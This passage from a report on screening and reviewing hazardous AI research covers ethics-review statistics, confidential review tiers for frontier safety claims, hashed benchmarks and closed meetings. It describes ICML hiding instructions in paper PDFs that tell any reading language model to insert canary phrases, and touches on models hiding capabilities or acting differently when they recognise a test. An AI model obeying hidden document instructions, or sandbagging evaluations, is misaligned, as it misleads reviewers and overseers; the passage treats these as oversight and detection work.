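Ethics reviewers only advise the people who select the papers. According to NeurIPS (2026), the conference has rarely rejected a paper for a gross ethical violation, and when it has, it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The organisers do not publicly label flagged submissions, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to release the ethics review. This discretion also avoids drawing attention to hazardous material.

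### How many flags concern misuse

In 2021, about 20% of flagged NeurIPS papers carried a flag for inappropriate applications. The share was 13% in 2022 and 19% in 2023. (NeurIPS printed 21% for 2023, apparently because it divided by the previous year's total.) Each year, these flags covered about one in 200 main-track submissions.

Only some of those papers would have helped an attacker, because the category also includes human rights concerns. Bengio and colleagues' list of the problems that came up most often in 2021 includes systems that could generate fake content for misinformation, facial and voice recognition for surveillance, and attacks on publicly deployed systems whose operators had not been properly warned. The attacks are closest to the hazards that AI safety researchers worry about, and nothing on the list concerns weapons.

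Other conferences report a similar mix. FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had 45 flagged papers, most often because they did not mention review by an ethics committee. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) describes seven papers that the language-processing conference accepted conditionally. In most cases the organisers wanted clarification about human participants, ethics approval or whether the data collection respected a website's terms of service. Six of the seven papers were published.

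The low count of misuse flags is little reassurance about hazardous papers, because it may partly reflect what reviewers look for. A reviewer who checks for consent, documentation and fair data will often find real problems, but a team can obtain every approval, document its data perfectly and still publish a method that makes an attack easier.

Biology journals have screened for danger more directly. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001 had raised concern about bioterrorism, the editors of *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and other journals issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that editors may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, and that such a paper should be modified or not published. The American Society for Microbiology already had a procedure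 for giving worrying manuscripts a second review. Its editors referred only a handful out of many thousands, which could mean that dangerous papers were rare or that editors missed most of them.

### False alarms and missed papers

Reviewers flag many papers that turn out to be harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that, among papers with two ethics reviews in 2021, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% and disagreed about whether there was one in roughly another quarter. Some reviewers had flagged a paper simply because it presented its results badly. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track and 50 of 81 in the datasets track. The form let reviewers explain a flag only by choosing a category, and more than 100 main-track flags had no category, so the organisers had to work out by hand what the reviewer might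 have meant.

The Association for Computational Linguistics handles this with less work by having its ethics chairs look at flagged papers first and send only the doubtful ones to a full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) gives 391 flagged papers, of which the chairs identified 75 for full review. The reported decisions were 1 paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major issues and 4 recommendations to reject, so few false alarms got past the first look. ACL Rolling Review's guidance for reviewers, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, explains that many people wrongly flag papers for lacking an ethics section, a mistake that chairs can easily spot. The figures do not show whether the chairs also dismissed some papers that deserved a full review.

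Missed papers are harder to count, because nobody reviews them. The best evidence is a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only 3 of the same papers. Each committee caught about one in seven of the papers the other flagged. This was only slightly better than chance, which would have produced an overlap of less than one paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) links the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. Reviewers might agree more often about a paper with an obvious recipe for harm, and some of the disputed flags were false alarms.

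Most flagged papers are flagged by only one reviewer. In 2021, only 8 NeurIPS papers were flagged by more than one. Nishi and colleagues found the same pattern at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the largest machine learning conferences. In most of the 25 cases they read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern. If that reviewer had been assigned a different paper, the conference would probably have missed the problem.

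As conferences grow, it becomes harder to find reviewers with the right expertise. NeurIPS warned in 2025 that a larger pool of reviewers is likely to include less experienced people, and that its existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge newly popular subjects. Ethics reviewers may also lack expertise in the relevant hazard. Of the 105 ethics reviewers NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness and 34 in privacy or security.

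Organisers can also miss hazardous papers if they screen only those likely to be accepted. In 2023 ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed a lower-scoring paper only if it was being considered for acceptance. This is a sensible way to keep unethical work out of the programme, but ICLR makes all submissions public after the decisions, including those it rejects, so a badly written paper containing a dangerous method could become public without an ethics review.

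### The base-rate problem

Even a very good screen for hazardous papers produces mostly false alarms when such papers are rare. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions, 20 of which are hazardous, and its screen catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The screen would flag 18 hazardous papers and about 400 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true number of hazardous papers.

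The screen catches 18 of the 20 hazardous papers and misses 2. It also flags 2% of the other 19,980, which is about 400. The organisers now have 418 flagged papers, of which about 4% are hazardous. In general, if *N* is the number of submissions, *H* the number of hazardous ones, *c* the share of hazardous papers caught and *w* the share of harmless papers wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are correct = *cH* / (*cH* + *w*(*N* − *H*)).

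Because *N* is much larger than *H*, the result depends heavily on *w*. The table shows how the result changes with different screens. The third row uses the overlap between the two NeurIPS committees as a rough guide to how many hazardous papers reviewers might catch. In the last row, specialists read every paper that the first screen flagged, keep the flag on 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly keep it on 10% of the others.

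| Screen | Hazardous papers caught, out of 20 | Harmless papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Catches 13%, wrongly flags 2% | 3 | 400 | Under 1% |
| First screen as in the top row, then specialists | 16 | 40 | 29% |

A second stage helps a great deal, but it misses two more of the hazardous papers and requires many specialist reviewers. Having two specialists read each of the 418 papers means 836 assessments. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to assess at most five papers each, and at that rate the work would take 168 people. The conference has recruited several times that number, but for a much wider range of problems, and few of them are likely to know enough about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

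Whether 400 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to flagged papers. If a specialist takes a quick look at each one, the authors may barely notice. If the conference restricted their publication, it would hold back about 22 harmless papers for every dangerous one. A flag should therefore only start an inquiry.

The list of flagged papers would itself need protection because it would make hazardous papers easier for an attacker to find. One in 23 papers on the list would be hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 among all 20,000 submissions.

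### Screening by software

NeurIPS has used simple automated searches since 2021. That year, late in the review process, the organisers searched submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and for terms related to surveillance and face or voice generation. The searches found papers that no reviewer had flagged. Bengio and colleagues recommended running them early and systematically in future, and the 2022 organisers used a similar search.

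Keyword searches work well for hazards that already have a name, but badly for new ones. They also flag defensive work, which uses the same vocabulary as attacks. A search for "jailbreak" or "pathogen" would flag a large part of the AI safety literature, making the few hazardous papers hard to find.

A language model can take account of context, so it might do better. Conferences have begun to test such models on related tasks. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a NeurIPS trial in which an assistant checked 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, against the conference's submission checklist. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, includes among official uses of AI a large trial of AI-written reviews that the AAAI conference,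 a large general meeting on AI, ran in 2026. Neither trial provides a rate at which the software caught or missed hazardous content, which a conference would need to fill in the table above.

Early results on ordinary reviewing suggest some caution. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports a small preliminary test in which an OpenAI model reviewed two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each, and gave them average ratings of 8.3 and 8 out of 10. Two papers prove little, and newer models are much more capable, but a screener that approves of nearly everything is useless for finding rare dangers. Collu and colleagues also showed that submissions can be written to mislead language models, and Wang and colleagues confirm this from other studies.

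A proper test of hazard screening would need a set of papers that specialists had already sorted into dangerous and harmless. Specialists might find it difficult to agree on the sorting, given how widely the experts who judged the iGEM projects disagreed. The set would also contain some of the field's most dangerous papers, so its owners could not publish it, and other groups could not easily check a claim that a model had scored well.

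Confidentiality also limits the choice of software. If a conference sends submissions to a model that runs on an outside company's servers, it shares possibly hazardous text with that company. It could run a model on its own machines, but it would then have to secure them and could use only models whose weights it can obtain.

For now, the safest use of a language model is probably to flag additional papers for human review. If it missed a hazardous paper, the conference would be no worse off than before, provided that trust in the model did not make reviewers less watchful. Using it to clear papers without human review would be much riskier.

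### Papers that have already left the conference's hands

A conference can reject a paper, but its authors can still release it elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues searched ICLR's public reviews from 2022 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly count rising from 107 to 1,100. Of these submissions, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers looked for later public versions of them by comparing titles, authors and abstracts, and confirmed 446 matches by reading each pair.

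In 217 of the 446 cases, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76 papers (17%) had visible changes to the methods or to procedures such as consent and data access. Some authors made concessions while the original reviewers could still raise their scores, then withdrew those concessions after the paper was rejected. The study probably understates the effect of flags, since it could not count projects that authors abandoned because of them. It also covers every kind of ethical concern, and authors might respond differently to a warning that their paper could help someone build a weapon.

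Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the concern without seeing the earlier reviews or scores. This would suit hazardous papers well, because the second conference's reviewers may not notice the danger themselves. However, it relies on authors being honest, and conferences would need to share some records to check what authors report.

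Preprints are a bigger gap in screening. The main ethics review period at NeurIPS 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, with emergency reviews until 13 August. A preprint posted on the day of the submission deadline could therefore be public for two months before an ethics reviewer read the paper. Rejecting the paper then would deny the authors a publication but leave the method online.

Preprint servers run their own checks, which differ by field. The biology server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv screen submissions for material that could endanger public health or biosecurity. At arXiv, where machine learning researchers post most of their preprints, moderators mainly check that a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. Because they see a paper before the public does, they are better placed than a conference to stop it. But they have to work quickly across a whole subject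 area and cannot study each paper for hidden dangers.

Withdrawing a preprint does not solve the problem either, because arXiv keeps earlier versions available and other sites may have copied them. A conference could require authors to have papers on listed subjects screened before posting them, and refuse any that were not. That would give authors a reason to wait if they cared more about acceptance than about being first. Others could still post the paper on a personal website or in a code repository, where no moderator would read it beforehand.

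## Confidential peer review

After screeners identify a paper as hazardous, someone still has to judge whether its science is sound. In confidential peer review, approved reviewers see evidence that the published paper leaves out. Without it, authors who want to withhold details may not publish at all.

*Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) gives examples from biology. Over five years, six manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals raised dual-use concerns, and two of them never appeared because their authors wanted to withhold details of their methods. Harold Garner, a genome scientist, had found a way to put a genetic "barcode" into laboratory strains of dangerous pathogens so that investigators could trace a stolen one. He worried that a paper would show criminals how to evade the method, so he described it in a report for a few government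 agencies instead of a journal article.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS offer authors another option. The conference would have to change its author checklist, appoint a panel and sign agreements with outside organisations before most of the plan could work.

### Listing the claims

The plan covers frontier AI safety claims, which are published assertions that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A test score counts only when it appears in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion as evidence that a developer may release the model or that the safeguards are good enough.

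Vishwarupe and colleagues would apply the rules to any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rules would also cover a smaller model if the paper reports a test of whether the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks on its own, copy itself, or deceive people strategically. They would apply whatever the test found, so that authors could not escape them by playing down their results.

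Authors would list every such claim in the paper. For each one, they would name the material a reader needs to check it, say how much of that material they will release, and describe the scope of the test. The scope includes which version of the model they tested, whether the test was offline or in live use, which safeguards and other components were running, and what remains uncertain. These details matter because a laboratory may test a version with its refusals removed and then release a different one. A scope statement lets readers see where the test differs from real use, although it cannot remove those differences.

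### The three tiers

Each claim then goes into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for repeating the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence to approved reviewers; a summary and the reasons for redaction to everyone else | Strong conclusions, with stated limits |
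| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons why nobody outside can check it | Background only |

The public tier is the default. For the restricted tier, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule they call "right-scaling", which limits each claim to what the independently examinable evidence supports. Authors may mention a result that can't be independently checked as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. A paper whose main finding rests on such a result is unsuitable as an empirical safety paper.

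This rule is strict. It lets developers say the least about the most dangerous tests, however good the evidence, because that evidence may be too sensitive even for confidential review. Vishwarupe and colleagues give working test systems for weapons assistance as an example. The rule is still defensible, because readers who cannot check a result, and know of nobody independent who has, are relying on the developer's word.

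Authors might ask for more secrecy than they need, to avoid the work of releasing material or to hide weak evidence. Ordinary reviewers would check whether the tier suits the claim, and the confidential reviewers could move material into the public tier. If the authors refused to release it, the senior reviewers would weaken the claim in their summary, and the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. A paper submitted for confidential review in bad faith would be rejected.

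The other two labels would be "Publicly Reproducible" and "Confidentially Reviewed". Vishwarupe and colleagues took the idea from the Association for Computing Machinery, which already puts badges on papers to show whether their code and data are available, reviewed or validated. Authors can earn some of these badges by showing proprietary material to reviewers without releasing it.

In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to its checklist and ask for the list of claims, which requires no secure facilities. These steps alone would let readers see which conclusions rest on evidence that no outsider has seen. The labels would follow in the third year.

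### The panel and its hosts

Confidential review would begin in the second year, with at most five papers. A panel of five to seven people would serve fixed three-year terms. Its members could be academics who have had no money from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months, staff of national AI safety institutes, or researchers from independent evaluators such as METR, if no single developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. Members would recuse themselves from reviewing a paper if they had written another with one of its authors in the past five years, owned a significant stake in the company behind it, or had close family working there. Industry researchers could advise on a paper but not vote.

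A single expert could replace the panel when the material is confidential but harmless, such as a company's private testing software. Anything on weapons, cyberattacks, deception or large-scale risk would need the full panel.

NeurIPS has no secure facilities, so outside hosts would hold the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest the national institutes, METR, the Centre for AI Safety and suitable academic laboratories. The senior organisers would choose the host by subject, so that authors could not seek out the most lenient one. Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements, work inside the host's systems and keep no copies. The host would log who opened what.

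This creates a problem for double-blind review, because a host cannot safely accept dangerous files from a stranger. Vishwarupe and colleagues solve it by revealing the authors' names only to the host. The panel receives the evidence with a code that ties it to its source, and the ordinary reviewers, who judge the rest of the paper, also see no names. But a panel that examines an unreleased model can often guess who built it, since few companies could have. Panel members also cannot recuse themselves over conflicts of interest with authors they cannot identify, so someone who knows the names would have to check them against the members' declarations.

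The plan is also unclear about who reads the evidence. In one appendix, the NeurIPS panel studies it in the host's secure environment. In another, the host's own reviewers study it and write the verdict, and the NeurIPS panel checks that the verdict is consistent with the rules. If the hosts do the reading, NeurIPS is mostly endorsing the judgement of outside institutions, and its rules for choosing panel members offer much less protection.

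Both versions produce a public adequacy statement of 200 to 500 words, printed with the paper. Without revealing any of the evidence, the statement records whether the choice of tier was right, what caveats apply to each claim, which members recused themselves and which organisation hosted the review.

### A weapons-risk paper goes through the process

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the plan with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. According to its title, a form of refusal training keeps the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons below a critical threshold. The name suggests seven billion parameters, and a model that small would probably fall under the compute threshold, but the paper is in scope because it reports a test of weapons assistance. The authors list three claims:

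- On 2,400 private prompts about weapons, the model stays below the threshold for a medium level of help (controlled tier).
- On a public set of harmful prompts, the training raises the share that the model refuses from 71% to 94% (public tier).
- In 90 days of use, monitoring found no sign of escalating incidents (restricted tier).

Anyone can check the public result by running the same prompts. The monitoring result stays in the paper as background but may not be the basis for a release decision. According to the scope statement, the private test was run offline on a version close to launch, with its safeguards switched off, and used only direct questions.

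An organisation with chemical and biological expertise would be the natural host for the review panel. The authors send it the prompts and their sources, the scoring rules, the reasons for the threshold, the score for each prompt, access to the model and some records of its internal activity. The panel concludes that the evidence adequately supports the claim within its stated scope, and lists three caveats. Another AI model scored the answers and, on a sample of 200, disagreed with most human judges about 8% of the time, but the authors did not include this error in the threshold calculation. They did not test the model being evaluated with software that lets it work through a task in steps. They also did not examine whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

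The example shows that a confidential reviewer can find a scoring problem that readers of the paper alone could not. Those readers could also easily misread the verdict. If the 8% held for the whole test, the scoring model would have differed from the human judges on about 190 of the 2,400 answers. Whether that matters depends on how close the model came to the threshold, which the sample summary does not give. The summary describes the three gaps as minor, but a real attacker could use the kind of software that the authors left out. The panel asks for a note about scope but, in the excerpt that Vishwarupe and colleagues provide, does not ask for a change to the title, which claims more than the evidence can support.

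### How many papers a panel could handle

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing five papers would take 200 to 300 panel-hours, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. Each member of a panel of five to seven people would therefore spend between 29 and 60 hours a year, which is a heavy but not impossible load for a volunteer.

At the same rate, 100 papers would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours. If nobody did more work than a member of the first panel, the conference would need 20 panels, with 100 to 140 people in total. A hundred papers is less than half a percent of the number NeurIPS received in 2025, but few of its current ethics reviewers could probably judge a weapons test.

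If demand grew, Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep the full panel for the claims that matter most to governance and send others to a single member or to a host's own reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 100 papers went to a full panel and the other 80 went to one reviewer each, who spent as long on a paper as a panel member would. The total would fall to between 1,300 and 2,200 hours. But the plan requires a full panel for every claim about weapons or cyberattacks, so the reduction depends on how many of the 100 papers make no such claims. The hours per paper are also a guess, since nobody has run the pilot.

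### Classified journals and weapons laboratories

Governments have organised the review of secret research for decades. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists in the American national laboratories adapted to Cold War secrecy by forming a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees.

The *Journal of Defense Research*, which the Pentagon's research agency sponsored from 1969, was a refereed journal of classified papers. Most of them are apparently still classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy. In 1985 a task force of defence scientists reviewed the journal and concluded that it was "mission essential", duplicated no other source and posed no unacceptable security risk, according to a summary in The Black Vault's *Journal of Defense Research* records. This evidence is favourable,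 but it comes from the people the journal served and concerns whether they found it useful. The summary contains no figures on how often referees caught mistakes.

The *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE) began in 2013 for cybersecurity research that authors cannot publish openly. According to its official NITRD page, it takes papers once a year, by 11 July, and people with access can read it on two secure government networks. Its editors promised qualified reviewers and a board drawn from inside and outside government. They also asked authors for titles and abstracts that could appear in public indexes, so that outsiders would know the work existed.

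Outsiders have learned little about JSCoRE. In 2018 the National Security Agency released the tables of contents of its first three volumes after a freedom of information request. Many titles were blacked out, and the rest were not very informative, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*. One of the withheld titles had already appeared in a public report by government auditors. The critic Biddle scoffs at the claim that JSCoRE is peer-reviewed and calls a secret journal "a kaffeeklatsch, not a scientific forum". He offers no evidence that its reviews are poor, but outsiders cannot confirm their quality.

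Other restricted journals work similarly. The US Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) publishes a quarterly journal for classified and controlled research, and DTIC (2020) describes its peer review as rigorous. The *Journal of Directed Energy*, for research on weapons such as lasers, sends classified manuscripts to a separate Limited Edition, according to DEPS's *Submit Unclassified*. Some classified symposia encourage speakers to submit papers to restricted journals.

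The nuclear weapons laboratories have had more outside scrutiny. While the United States still tested its weapons, a test explosion would expose a bad design even if reviewers had approved it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that when testing stopped, the laboratories had to rely much more on review by their own experts and those at the other laboratories. The National Academies found that, despite decades of experience and very high stakes, Livermore and Los Alamos had no written guidance, apart from certain major reviews, on when a review was necessary, who should take part or what to do about its findings. Sandia, the third laboratory, had useful guidance.

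In an older, harsher complaint reproduced by LASG, a campaign group, a young Los Alamos weapons designer says, "There's no peer review of the work that's done here." He thought that people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He was one disgruntled employee, and his remark doesn't show what the whole laboratory was like, but the risk he describes is real wherever few people are allowed to see a result.

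A NeurIPS panel would be weaker than a classified journal such as JSCoRE in one way. Everyone with the right clearance can read JSCoRE's full papers, so a reader may find a mistake years after the referees missed it. Under the NeurIPS plan, only the panel and the host would be certain to see the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues' sample summary includes an offer of later access for qualified researchers. Without that access, a mistake by the panel could easily go uncorrected.

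### Scoring a test without revealing the answers

Some evidence can stay secret without a review panel. An ordinary test on biological weapons would come with an answer key that amounted to a handbook. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way to publish tests of dangerous knowledge without their answers, so that anyone can score a model they have access to.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. Websites store passwords this way, which lets them check a password without keeping a readable copy. Bricman's procedure has four steps:

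1. Several experts each write questions in their field and hash the answers. They send the readable questions and the hashed answers to an auditor.
2. The auditor passes each expert the others' questions. The experts answer those they can, and hash these answers too.
3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in readable form, with the hashed answers.

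To score a model, a tester asks it a question, hashes its reply and checks whether the result matches the hash of the experts' answer. The auditor can check that the experts agree without learning their answers.

Each question needs one short, exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter produces an entirely different hash. This rules out many tests that matter for AI safety, such as grading a long set of instructions or judging whether a jailbreak produced something useful. The questions also remain public, and a careful list of what experts consider important could be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

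The main weakness is that attackers can guess answers. If the answer is yes or no, an attacker can hash both words and see which one matches. Bricman recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function, and gives settings at which one core of an ordinary 2023 processor needs about a minute for each attempt. He also mixes the question into the hash, so attackers cannot use one table of hashed answers for every question.

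| What the attacker knows | Attempts needed | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| The answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals | Up to 10,000 | Up to 7 days |
| The same, but a language model ranks the answer among its 50 likeliest | Up to 50 | Under an hour |

The bottom row describes the most serious attack. A model that rarely gets the answer right at the first attempt may still rank it near the top of a list of guesses, and an attacker can then check those guesses against the published hash to find the correct one. Bricman acknowledges this and replies that a model that ranks the answer so highly already contains that knowledge to some extent. That is partly true, but a person about to attempt something dangerous would gain a great deal from learning which of 50 suggestions was right. The attack also becomes more effective as models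 improve. A slower hash would increase the computing time an attacker needs, but it would also slow down honest testers: at a minute per answer, a test of 1,000 questions already takes one core about 17 hours.

Hashing also does not reveal when a model withholds an answer it could give. A low score on a hashed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, and a panel would still need to ask how hard the testers had tried to get correct answers from it.

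### Reviewers who use AI tools

Any form of confidential review can fail if a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 111 conferences and journals, collected in May 2026.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
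| Allowed for some purposes | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Official AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Of the 18 medical journals that allow reviewers some use of AI, 15 forbid them to upload the manuscript. Most AI conferences with partial rules let reviewers use AI to improve their language. Fichtl and colleagues suggest that medicine is stricter because it has more developed institutions for publication ethics.

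There is now good evidence that many reviewers break rules on using language models. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, ran two policies side by side. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the reviewers taken afterwards. Of those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model anyway, while 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

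The anonymous survey received 1,486 responses from a conference with nearly 18,000 reviewers. It left out people the organisers had already caught, and those who volunteered to respond may differ from those who didn't, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Many of the breaches also did no harm to security, because a reviewer who judges a paper using a model running on their own computer leaks nothing.

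To catch offenders, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper covered by the ban, telling any language model that read it to include in its answer two phrases drawn at random from about 170,000. If both phrases turned up in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and rejected 497 of their submissions. But the check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. It misses anyone who retypes a passage, removes the phrases or uses a tool that ignores hidden instructions. It also detects a breach only after the reviewer has given the paper to a model, which is too late to contain a dangerous method.

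The looser policy allowed reviewers to upload papers to what ICML called "privacy-compliant" tools, meaning services that do not train on users' data and keep it for a limited time, including ordinary consumer accounts with training switched off. The organisers admitted that this was an oversimplification. These conditions may be reasonable protection for an author who fears that someone will steal an idea, but they are too weak for hazardous material, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could read the text while the company stored it.

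A complete ban on using AI to review hazardous papers would probably reduce review quality very little. In the ICML experiment, the organisers randomly moved some papers from the looser policy to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these papers, against 26.5% of those that stayed, and average scores were almost identical. Many people broke the ban, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of full compliance, but Kim and colleagues found signs that the ban did reduce AI use. A host could go further and have reviewers read the evidence only on its own machines, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, perhaps with a language model installed there for optional use.

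### Capture, leaks and industry withdrawal

The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies, so a panel might come to favour the developers it is supposed to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues address this with rules on funding, shares, family, co-authorship and fixed terms. These rules deal better with money than with access, which is what an AI safety institute needs most from developers. An institute that examines models before release has a reason not to offend the companies that let it in. It may also have tested the same model already, in which case its staff would be reviewing a claim close to their own published findings, and the list of conflicts does not cover that. Stricter rules would exclude more people from a very small field. If three members of a seven-person panel had to stand aside, only four would be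 left to reach a verdict.

Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on secure hosts, confidentiality agreements and access logs to prevent leaks. The ban on copies should stop most careless leaks, including through chatbots. Logs show who opened a file, which discourages theft and helps any later investigation. But a reviewer can still remember an idea and repeat it, perhaps without meaning to. The best protection is to keep the group of reviewers small, but this conflicts with handling more papers. If each reviewer had a 1% chance of leaking something in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 7% with 7 reviewers and about 76% with 140. The risk to any one paper need not rise if each panel sees only its own papers, but the first scandal might still end the whole scheme.

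The reply about industry is the weakest. Critics expect companies to stop submitting safety papers if the conference asks for too much. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that laboratories want the prestige of peer review, and that regulators give more weight to reviewed findings. As evidence, they say that the field's three main methods for training safe behaviour appeared "at or around NeurIPS", but they cite one of them, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as a preprint. Their leading example of a claim that outsiders cannot check, the safety case for Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in the company's own reports, so the new rules would not have covered it even if NeurIPS had applied them in full.

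Laboratories send technical papers to conferences, so the rules would reach some important claims. Regulators could make the rules matter more by giving less weight to safety claims that no independent reviewer has seen. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that if a laboratory can't meet even the controlled tier, "that is information about the claim". Readers would learn this only if the laboratory submitted the paper and accepted the "Restricted Claim" label. A company that expects to do badly in review can instead publish the claim on its own website, where no panel will comment on it.

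## Running a closed scientific meeting

A few reviewers in a secure room can judge whether a hazardous result is sound, but they cannot replace an audience, where someone from a neighbouring field may spot a mistake or a better use for the work. A closed meeting keeps part of that discussion while admitting only approved participants and setting rules on what they may say and take away. American defence researchers have held such meetings for decades.

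The main US rule for classified meetings is in 32 CFR part 117, which sets out how companies with a security clearance must protect classified information. It covers any conference, seminar or training course at which someone discloses classified information (eCFR). Regular closed meetings include the Military Operations Research Society (MORS) symposium, held yearly for about 1,000 defence analysts, and meetings on rocket, missile and gun propulsion run by JANNAF, a joint committee of the US armed services and NASA.

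### Sponsor and site

A company that wants to hold a classified meeting must find a government agency willing to take charge of security, normally the one with the main interest in the subject. The company's request must explain what the government would gain and why the usual channels for sharing classified information are not enough. It must also include the topics, dates, place, draft invitation and names of any foreign representatives. The agency then approves the security arrangements, the announcements and the people attending.

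Most AI safety results are not classified, so no agency has a duty to check a meeting about them. The organisers would have to find a sponsor themselves. A national AI safety institute would be the obvious candidate, although it might have its own results on the programme.

Classified sessions must take place at a government installation or at a cleared company's premises. An older Department of Defense guide allows exceptions, but only with a senior official's written approval in advance. MORS held its June 2026 symposium at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado. JANNAF could use a Pittsburgh hotel the same month because its meeting was unclassified.

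### Vetting participants

Everyone at a classified session needs a clearance and a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires the information. The security officer at each participant's employer verifies the clearance and the reasons for attending, and the sponsoring agency or its delegate decides whether those reasons are good enough. Guards admit only people who are on a list and show official photo identification.

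JANNAF's *Security Clearance Certification Form* (2025) shows how much paperwork a closed meeting involves. For the classified sessions in January 2026, participants had to be US citizens with at least a SECRET clearance and a need-to-know in rocket, missile, space or gun propulsion. University researchers, consultants and company staff also needed a government official to certify their need-to-know. The forms were due more than five weeks before the meeting opened.

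A meeting can be unclassified and still closed. JANNAF's *Meeting Invitation* (2026) barred all foreign nationals from the Pittsburgh meeting, which had 44 sessions and more than 200 presentations. Participants from outside government needed a current government contract or an official sponsor, and their employers had to be certified to receive militarily critical technical data.

MORS is less strict. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 137/26* (2026), a notice to its staff about the symposium, explains that only people who present or attend classified talks need to have their clearance verified. MORS also accepts clearances from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), which share intelligence with the United States. Its calendar for 2026 was:

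| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Authors submit abstracts, all unclassified |
| 24 March | Session chairs tell authors whether they have a place |
| 24 April | Clearances due from other Five Eyes countries |
| 1 May | Clearances due from US citizens |
| 15 May | Authors upload unclassified presentations and disclosure forms |
| 8–11 June | Symposium |

The Coast Guard's notice, sent on 19 May, gives 22 May as the deadline for US clearances, so the organisers apparently allowed more time. Even so, the process took over three months from abstract to talk, compared with seven months at NeurIPS. MORS saves time by choosing talks from abstracts of at most 3,000 characters. This also keeps secrets out of the submission system, but the chairs have to select classified talks without reading the classified part. An AI safety meeting that did the same would need a separate confidential review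 if acceptance was meant to indicate that the evidence was good.

### Clearing talks and separating sessions

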